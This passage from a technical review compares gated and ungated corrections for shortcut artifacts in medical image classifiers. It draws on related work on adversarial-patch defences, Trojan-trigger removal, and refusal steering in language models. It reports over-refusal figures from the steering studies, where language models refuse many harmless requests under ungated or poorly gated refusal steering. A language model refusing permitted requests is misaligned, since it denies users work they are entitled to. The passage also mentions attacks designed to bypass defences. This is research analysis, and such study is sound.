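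Cheplygina and colleagues retrained the detector on PadChest images, so its lower score on PadChest doesn't show that it fails at a new hospital. They had only about 1,000 of these images, all labeled as showing some kind of tube. Telling a drain from a feeding tube is probably harder than telling a drain from no tube.

A coding agent built a more accurate detector for *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026). The agent set a very low cut-off of 0.05 to avoid missing drains, and the detector found all of them in the held-out images, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The errors, on 2.9% of images, were therefore all false positives. These X-rays all showed a collapsed lung and many had drains, so the share of clean images wrongly flagged was higher than 2.9%. In the NIH-CXR14 test set used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen,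 Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), 63% of X-rays with a collapsed lung have a drain label. If the held-out images had the same proportion, the false positive rate would be about 8%.

Separately trained detectors are thus not necessarily better than detectors built on the classifier's activations, which reached an AUROC of 0.95 or more for pacemakers in the later layers of VGG16 and ResNet50. But pacemakers and drains are not equally easy to see, and none of these studies compares the two kinds of detector on the same artifact.

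Researchers also often leave out the images that are hardest for a detector to classify. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a drain detector that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. With so few images, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.94. They then kept only the X-rays that scored above the 90th percentile or below the 10th percentile of the validation scores. This makes sense for building a dataset, but a gate has to classify every patient's X-ray, including those with scores in between.

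Kina and Petersen also tested a correction that recalibrates the classifier's score differently depending on whether the X-ray has a drain. AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain pointed to the wrong diagnosis, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where it pointed to the right one. These results come from images on which the detector was confident, so they don't show how well the correction would work on those where the detector was unsure.

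A missed drain could cause a larger error with this correction than with a gate. Suppose that 75% of training X-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without a drain. To adjust both groups to 50%, the correction divides the odds by 3 if there is a drain and multiplies them by 3 if there is not. A score of 60% for an X-ray with a drain should fall to 33%, but if the detector misses the drain, the correction raises the score to 82%, whereas a gate would leave it at 60%.

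### Which clean inputs resemble the artifact

The earlier argument against gating depends on false positives falling on the inputs that projection harms most, and research on probes gives some reason to expect that they do. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes to recognise 148 kinds of object from the activations of a ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each probe. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object.

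The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for chance. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar scenes. The ordinary probes therefore seem to rely heavily on context, so a horse probe, for example, might respond to fields and fences.

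These probes were much less accurate than those for medical artifacts, so the problem may be milder for a conspicuous band-aid. But an artifact's context includes the class it usually appears with. Bareeva and colleagues trained their reflection detectors on natural examples, most of which show benign keratoses. If the detectors partly learned to recognise keratoses, their false positives will cluster among clean keratoses. Projection may then remove evidence for the correct diagnosis from those images. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't break down the detectors' errors by class.

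False positives might also be more common in some groups of patients, such as those with pale skin, whose clean images score high for reflections. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* warns that a network can confuse a lesion's colour patterns with natural variation in skin tone. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that hair in ISIC2019 is hard to mark when it resembles the skin tone or the lesion's texture, and combines a neural network with manual work to mark it. A hair detector could therefore make different errors for different skin tones. On chest X-rays, a drain detector may err most often on patients with other tubes, who tend to be the sickest.

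A low overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean images and all the flagged images come from the palest 5% of patients, it flags 40% of the clean images in that group. None of the studies discussed here reports false positive rates by skin tone, age, sex or diagnosis, so we don't know how common such concentrations are.

### Which artifacts the detector misses

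Small, faint or partly hidden artifacts are the most likely to escape detection. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes how easily people overlook or misidentify implanted devices on X-rays that are tiny, look alike or have little contrast with the surrounding tissue. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, the ink in one skin photograph was so faint that the photograph's label listed no marker, yet the photograph scored high for skin markers. Detectors based on activations can therefore find some artifacts that annotators miss.

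A detector may be more likely to miss a partly visible artifact if the network responds to only one part of it. The black circle covers a large area, but heatmaps of the detector's score highlighted mainly its border, so a photograph cropped to leave the border barely visible might score low. If the classifier also relies on the border, missing the artifact in such a photograph would do little harm, because the classifier would hardly respond to it either.

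However, the classifier can rely heavily on artifacts that the gate misses. Bareeva and colleagues blame such misses for VGG16's poor recovery on skin photographs with an added reflection.

Removing the artifact from an image and measuring how much the prediction changes can show how much the classifier relies on the artifact. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) does this with a generative model that removes objects such as pacemakers from X-rays. In a classifier trained on data where every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.40. In a classifier trained on balanced data, the average change was 0.01. Running this test on just the images where a detector misses the artifact would show whether those misses affect the classifier's predictions.

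### New hospitals, cameras and patients

Most of the figures so far come from test images that resemble the training images. In use, images may come from a different camera or hospital, and the gate's cut-off can then be wrong even if the detector still ranks images well. Suppose the scores of clean images follow a bell curve and the cut-off flags the top 5%. If a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation, the gate flags 26% of clean images. AUROC doesn't change, because the scores of images with the artifact rise by the same amount. A hospital would therefore need to check the false positive rate on its own clean images.

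Direct measurements of such failures are scarce. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) trained a drain detector on MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray dataset, using labels extracted from radiology reports. With this detector's labels for NIH-CXR14, the paper closely reproduced earlier results, based on a radiologist's labels, on how classifiers perform with and without drains. The detector therefore probably labeled most drains correctly, but the paper's description gives no error rate for the new images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* also applied its detector to X-rays from several outside sources without checking the labels by hand, and warns that some may be wrong.

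A change in the patients can affect a detector's accuracy as much as a change of hospital. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained a drain detector only on X-rays with a collapsed lung, because only those had drain labels. They then used it to label X-rays without a collapsed lung, but reported no error rate on those images.

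Pedersen and colleagues later used these labels and found them unreliable. Of the five images they examined, three were labelled "no drain" but contained a drain. All three drains were small and near the edge of the image. Five images are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the errors fit the general pattern of small artifacts being missed.

The detector may also produce many false positives. It labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 test X-rays without a collapsed lung, or 46%, as having a drain. That seems high, although a drain can remain in place after the lung has re-expanded. If only a quarter of the 22,931 X-rays really showed a drain, the false positive rate would be at least 28%. A gate trained on one diagnosis and used on all diagnoses could have the same problem.

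Evidence from other kinds of activation-based detector suggests that artifact detectors may also be less reliable on unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the concepts active in a vision transformer matched the image. They matched less often when the images contained unfamiliar objects or had an unfamiliar appearance, and the decline was larger in later layers. These were general visual concepts rather than artifacts, but the gates of Bareeva and colleagues take their input from the last convolutional layer, so a similar decline could affect them.

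### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels distort both the detectors trained on them and the error rates measured against them. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, images labelled clean that had very high scores for rulers and pacemakers turned out to contain them. Suppose a detector finds every artifact and wrongly flags 1% of clean images, but 1% of the images labelled clean contain the artifact. The measured false positive rate is then about 2%, twice the true rate. Some of the detectors in the table may therefore be better than their average precision suggests.

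Discarding images that are hard to label also makes detectors look better than they are. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two students labelled drains in CheXpert and discarded the images they couldn't agree on. Kina and Petersen trained their detector on these labels. Cheplygina and colleagues used only the 3,543 of 3,709 images that both annotators were certain about. The discarded images probably include many of the faint and partly hidden drains that would be hardest for a gate to detect.

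People also disagree about which images contain an artifact. Cheplygina and colleagues compared non-expert labels with PadChest's own labels and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for drains and 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even a perfect drain detector would therefore appear to make errors when scored against at least one of the two sets of labels.

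Label errors can also hide a classifier's reliance on an artifact. If many images are wrongly labeled as having or lacking the artifact, a real difference between the two groups will look smaller, and an engineer may conclude that no correction is needed. Pedersen and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, while an earlier classifier they cite had 0.940 and 0.770. Because the classifiers differ, this comparison is only weak evidence that label errors reduced the gap.

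### From detector errors to corrected accuracy

None of the studies discussed here reports a gate's false positive and false negative rates together with corrected accuracy on the same images. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* comes closest, reporting both detection scores and corrected accuracy for the same planted artifacts. It doesn't give the gate's cut-off, but the accuracies show how much of the damage from ungated projection remains with gating.

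Ungated projection did the most damage to VGG16 on skin images, but the gate's false positives caused only about 2% of that damage. In this case, the critic was wrong to fear that most of the damage falls on the few wrongly flagged images.

The gates also seem to have missed few of the planted artifacts that affected predictions, since accuracy on images with the artifact was at least as high as with ungated projection.

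The results are less reassuring for the natural reflections that Bareeva and colleagues studied. The table compares the accuracy of each network's reflection detector on held-out examples with the results when the researchers added a reflection to every test image. The last two columns show by how many percentage points each correction reduced the reflection's share of the prediction.

| Network | Detector accuracy on held-out examples | Reduction with ungated projection | Reduction with the artifact gate |
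|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 25.2 | 7.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8% | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The gate with the most accurate detector achieved only about a third of the reduction that ungated projection achieved, while the gate with the least accurate detector achieved all of it. The detectors' accuracy on held-out examples therefore did not predict how well the gates handled added reflections.

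For VGG16, gated projection achieved 31% of the reduction in relevance and 20% of the gain in accuracy that ungated projection did. If the two were equally effective whenever the gate fired, the gate fired on only about a fifth to a third of the images. This estimate is rough because ungated projection also removed the directions for band-aids and skin markings.

Even so, it would have been hard to predict this many misses from the held-out accuracy. The three accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 61 images, on which VGG16's detector would have made four errors. If one image in six had a reflection, as the maximum ratio in the training data implies, the test set contained about ten reflections. Even if all four errors were misses, the detector would have found about 60% of the reflections.

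One possible explanation is that the detectors were trained on natural reflections, mostly on keratoses, and then tested on reflections pasted onto every kind of lesion. The pasted reflections may also have looked different from natural ones. Recording whether the gate fired on each test image, and whether the prediction changed, would help distinguish these explanations. These records would also give the error rates and the harm to wrongly flagged images without a new experiment.

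## What gated interventions outside concept removal show

Researchers in two neighbouring fields have compared corrected and uncorrected models on harmless inputs more often than those who study concept removal. One group protects image networks from adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker designs to cause errors. The other protects language models from harmful requests. In both fields, a correction that runs on every input can worsen results on ordinary ones.

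### Masking patches and repainting images

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a gate that works on pixels. A small network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks those above 50%. A second step fills in the shape by trying squares of a few plausible sizes and covering every one that roughly matches the marked area. The method blacks out the covered pixels and passes the photograph to an unmodified network that finds and labels objects. If no square matches, the photograph passes through unchanged.

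The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. In the last column, the attacker designs the patch to defeat both the network and the correction.

| Correction | Clean photographs | With a patch | With a patch aimed at the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression of every photograph | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
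| Smoothing of every photograph | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The score on clean overhead images was also unchanged, at 27.2, and with a different object-detection network it fell only from 44.5 to 44.4. False alarms must therefore have been rare or harmless. The ungated corrections in the table make different edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

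Liu and colleagues also tested 48 combinations of settings for the shape-filling step on 200 overhead images. The score on clean images was always 23.0 or 23.1, while the score with the largest patches ranged from 12.1 to 17.9. They could therefore choose the settings that removed patches best without lowering the clean score by more than 0.1.

Masking reduces accuracy so little partly because it removes a region of the image, whereas projection removes a direction in the activations. Putting a black square in the corner of a skin photograph doesn't affect how the network represents pale skin elsewhere. Masking an adversarial patch also loses nothing, since the patch has already overwritten the scene behind it, though Liu and colleagues point out that this isn't true of fainter patches. Masking would suit a coloured calibration patch beside a lesion, but not a reflection or a hair across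 the lesion.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) defends against Trojans without a gate. In a Trojan attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a flower sticker, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trigger resembles an artifact more closely than an adversarial patch does, because the network learns to rely on the trigger during training.

Februus computes a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the prediction, removes everything above a threshold, and uses a generative network to fill in the gap. It does this to every image, whether or not a trigger is present. The figures below are percent accuracy.

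| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| BTSR (Belgian traffic signs) | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

The correction reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to at most 0.25% of images. An ungated correction can reduce accuracy very little, although this was partly because Doan and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept the loss on held-out images below two points. Repainting also helped, since cutting out regions without repainting them lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

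The loss on clean images isn't always negligible. On German signs, their error rate rose by about half, from 3.2% to 4.9%. In both sign datasets, clean images were also classified less accurately than images that had contained a trigger, probably because the most influential region is the trigger in a triggered image but part of the sign in a clean one. A good gate would have avoided this loss. The same problem could arise with clean skin photographs, where the most influential region would often be the lesion.

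Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) warn in *DisPatch* that methods that detect and remove patches can delete harmless regions. Their alternative redraws the whole image with a generative model, then replaces only the pixels that changed most. It finds these by sorting all pixels into two groups, so it will replace something even in a clean image. They accept these false alarms because the replacement should closely resemble the original. That seems reasonable for a street scene, but a redrawn lesion could look natural yet lack the irregular border that a diagnosis depends on.

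A large benchmark also gives a reason not to judge a gate by its detector alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with patches. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but it restored the network's ability to find people better than any other defence, including the one that located patches most accurately. Average precision for people reached 76.5 with NutNet, while Segment and Complete raised it from 30.7 to 60.9.

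The benchmark also includes cases where correction lowered scores on patched images. YOLOv7, the network that the patches harmed least, scored 65.1 without a defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with another defence, DIFFender. When a patch does little damage, the side effects of correction can outweigh the benefit.

### A gate inside a robot's controller

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to artifact suppression because its method edits activations. The experiments used networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, with an adversarial patch appearing and disappearing in the camera's view. A linear probe checks the activations at each step. If it detects a patch, the method subtracts part of the contribution of one sparse autoencoder feature that tends to be active when a patch is visible.

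They compared this with applying the same kind of edit at every step, and with applying it only when a perfect detector found the patch. The table gives the percentage of 500 attempts in which the robot completed its task. In the rows for 3 and 10 appearances, the patch was visible for ten frames each time.

| Network | Patch appearances | Uncorrected | Ungated | Gated by probe | Perfect detector |
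|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 54.4 | 35.2 | 54.6 | – |
| π0.5 | 3 | 46.8 | 9.4 | 49.2 | 52.2 |
| π0.5 | 10 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| π0.5 | Always visible | 12.4 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| SmolVLA | None | 41.4 | 19.0 | 36.6 | – |
| SmolVLA | 3 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| SmolVLA | Always visible | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For π0.5, gating prevented the whole 19-point loss on clean runs. In runs where a patch appeared 3 or 10 times, the model's probe found 82–85% of the frames with a patch and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the others.

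With gating, SmolVLA still lost 4.8 points on clean runs, about a fifth of its loss without gating, although Horiba and colleagues had set the probe's threshold to flag at most 2% of clean development frames. With 500 attempts per condition, this difference could be chance. But a low error rate per frame can also affect many attempts. If a probe has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each frame, independently of the others, 95% of 300-frame attempts will contain at least one false alarm. An image classifier makes only one decision per photograph, so its errors don't accumulate this way.

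The ungated edit did serious damage even on clean runs, which suggests that relying on a sparse feature as its own gate is risky. Horiba and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on clean runs, so the feature that patches activate presumably also represents something in ordinary scenes.

When the patch was always visible, even a perfect detector lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4% to 7.4%. This case may be more relevant to photographs, because an artifact in a photograph is present for the whole decision, whereas a robot can recover after a patch disappears.

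The gate worked best against a plain picture of a robot gripper pasted into the scene. With ten appearances, it raised success from 4.4% to 33.6%, compared with 31.8% for a perfect detector and 0% for the ungated edit. In a separate test, the probe for this patch wrongly flagged 9.45% of clean frames. If it erred about as often during the attacks, most of its false alarms did little harm, which is evidence against the critic's concern that false alarms occur where they do the most damage.

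The probe trained on the adversarial patch didn't reliably detect other kinds of patch. It flagged every frame that had a random-noise patch, but only 5.7% of frames with a white patch and 2.2% of frames with a black one.

### Steering only harmful requests

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding a refusal vector makes the model more likely to decline a request, but it also makes the model decline harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a gate:

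h' = h + g(h) αv

Here v is the refusal vector, α sets its strength, and g(h) is 1 if the request seems harmful and 0 otherwise. The method, CAST, determines g(h) using a second vector, the condition vector.

To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over each request, centred them, and took the direction along which the examples varied most. The gate measures how closely a new request's activations line up with this direction. They chose the combination of layer and threshold with the best F1 score for separating the two sets. The gate checks the request once, and if it fires, the model adds the refusal vector throughout its answer.

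They tested seven models on 500 new harmless requests and 450 new harmful ones. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, then the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Unsteered | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 0.0 / 45.8 | 96.4 / 100.0 | 2.2 / 90.7 |
| Danube 3 | 0.6 / 46.2 | 46.0 / 77.1 | 1.8 / 69.8 |
| OLMo | 5.2 / 53.1 | 89.6 / 93.3 | 6.0 / 86.2 |
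| Zephyr | 0.2 / 35.8 | 94.8 / 99.3 | 6.8 / 88.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 1.0 / 19.3 | 91.8 / 98.0 | 2.4 / 83.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 3.0 / 80.7 | 80.6 / 84.4 | 3.2 / 86.7 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 2.4 / 25.8 | 98.6 / 99.1 | 3.0 / 83.3 |

Gating left at most 7% of the extra refusals of harmless requests that ungated steering caused. In six of the models, it kept 76–83% of the extra refusals of harmful requests, and in Qwen 1.5 32B it produced more refusals of harmful requests than ungated steering did. Gating therefore shifted much of the error from refused harmless requests to missed harmful ones, but greatly reduced the total.

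As with artifacts, the balance depends on prevalence. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, then with Zephyr's figures, gating would refuse about 52 more harmful requests and 653 more harmless ones. The threshold search used equal numbers of each, so its F1 score wouldn't have reflected this.

### A soft gate learned from harmless requests

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the on-off switch with an edit whose size depends on the request:

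h' = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should turn harmless activations into almost nothing and harmful ones into the refusal vector r. To achieve this, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from harmless requests and find the directions that those activations hardly use. They allow Δ to read only these directions, and then fit it so that Δh is as close as possible to r on harmful examples. Because the target r is the same for every harmful example, their solution simplifies to

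h' = h + λ(wᵀh)r

for some vector w. The score wᵀh acts as a soft gate, close to 0 for harmless requests and close to 1 for harmful ones. Like LEACE, the method measures along one direction and edits along another. It has no threshold, so a slightly suspicious request receives only a slight push.

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST and with adding r to every request. Each cell gives average performance on four tests with harmless requests, two of them on mathematics, then the percentage of attacks the model resisted.

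| Model | Unsteered | Ungated | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 / 48.0 | 29.1 / 100.0 | 30.2 / 80.6 | 67.3 / 91.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.6 / 20.6 | 19.7 / 100.0 | 30.1 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8 / 24.7 | 2.4 / 99.4 | 25.3 / 73.0 | 62.4 / 98.2 |

AlphaSteer lost less than two points on harmless requests and resisted more than 90% of attacks. CAST performed far worse than its own paper reported, scoring 0% on both mathematics tests with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its gate misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests. If so, the failure resembles an artifact detector's errors on data from a new hospital.

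False alarms can't fully explain this, though. Llama still scored 37% and 65% on the two mathematics tests when the refusal vector was added to every request. With a gate on that same edit, it would be unlikely to score 0%, so CAST's edit was probably harsher as well.

AlphaSteer's protection also depends on its sample of harmless requests. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a related method and found that performance on harmless inputs was slightly worse with few harmless examples and improved steadily as more were added.

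This kind of gate would have trouble with an artifact that shares its direction with useful evidence. If clean images vary along that direction because of pale skin, the gate must ignore the direction, so the artifact goes uncorrected. This protects clean images but leaves more artifacts in place, and the protection holds only if the clean sample includes enough patients with pale skin.

Later comparisons are less favourable to AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a simpler soft gate, with one number for each token (a piece of text). This method achieved a better balance than AlphaSteer on all three models tested. AlphaSteer lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, most on Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models on which Sheng and colleagues had found little loss.

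A gated method can also limit the harm of each false alarm by editing less of the activation. When the gate turns steering on, Fereidouni and colleagues edit only neurons that reliably distinguish the unwanted concept from the desired one.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests gates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is a harder test than using ordinary harmless requests. The test started with 50 harmful requests for each model that the model had answered. A language model then wrote ten harmless requests based on each one. Five kept the structure of the harmful request but changed its purpose, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless question.

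Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless neighbours that the model didn't refuse, then its accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Unsteered | Ungated | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 / 66.5 | 66.8 / 45.7 | 82.4 / 63.1 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2 / 62.0 | 63.2 / 40.4 | 91.4 / 60.8 | 95.8 / 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 / 68.3 | 47.8 / 62.1 | 70.8 / 68.2 | 73.8 / 65.8 |
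| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8 / 58.4 | 28.4 / 41.2 | 76.8 / 57.9 | 94.8 / 48.2 |

CAST's loss was 1% to 17% of the ungated loss on MMLU, and 22% to 53% of it on the harmless neighbours. These percentages are rough because Canesse and colleagues tuned each method separately, but they are the best evidence for the critic's argument about where errors occur. A gated intervention can cause little loss on a broad test and still cause much of the ungated loss on inputs that resemble its target.

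AlphaSteer did better than CAST on the neighbours in all four models, but it lost 2.5 to 10.3 points on MMLU, more than CAST did in each. A soft gate that slightly steers many ordinary inputs could explain this, but the study doesn't test that. AdaSteer, which *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes as adjusting the strength of steering to each request, answered between 65.3% and 96.0% of the neighbours.

Gated steering still increased refusals of harmful requests. The models refused 58.5–82.5% of the original harmful requests and their close variants with CAST, 65.8–92.5% with AlphaSteer, and 87.1–95.6% with ungated steering. Without steering, they refused at most 40.1%.

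A similar test on skin images would measure the harm to clean images that resemble the artifact, where false positives seem most likely. These could be photographs of pale skin for a reflection detector, or of round moles for a detector of round stickers.

### How far the comparison carries over

Adversarial patches and harmful requests may be easier to detect than natural artifacts. A patch has to disturb the network strongly to be useful to an attacker, and a harmful purpose usually affects the meaning of a whole request. The difference is small for a conspicuous artifact such as a band-aid, which linear probes detect very well, but it matters more for a faint reflection or a small chest drain.

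An attacker also chooses inputs that the gate will miss. Segment and Complete held up well when its own developers attacked it, but Zheng and colleagues found that they could substantially bypass many existing defences with attacks designed against them. Natural artifacts such as reflections don't adapt to the detector, so miss rates under such attacks are probably too pessimistic for them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to false positives, because most come from ordinary inputs in both settings. Natural artifacts may even lead to more false positives, since a detector can partly learn the diagnosis that they accompany.

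The edits also differ, since suppression removes a cue while steering adds a behaviour. CAST adds a vector of the same size to every flagged request, whereas the size of a projection depends on the input, so the harm from its false positives can vary much more. Unconditional refusal is also an unusually destructive baseline. It made most of Lee and colleagues' models refuse more than 80% of harmless requests, so almost any working gate would look good by comparison. Ungated projection often does much less damage, which leaves less for a gate to prevent.

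The results on harmful requests are the least applicable to artifact suppression. A model can refuse a request, as its engineers intended, without having to process the rest of it, but a classifier must still recognise the lesion from the evidence that remains after suppression. Horiba and colleagues' robots also had to work from the remaining evidence, which may be why their gate preserved performance on clean runs much better than it restored it on attacked ones.
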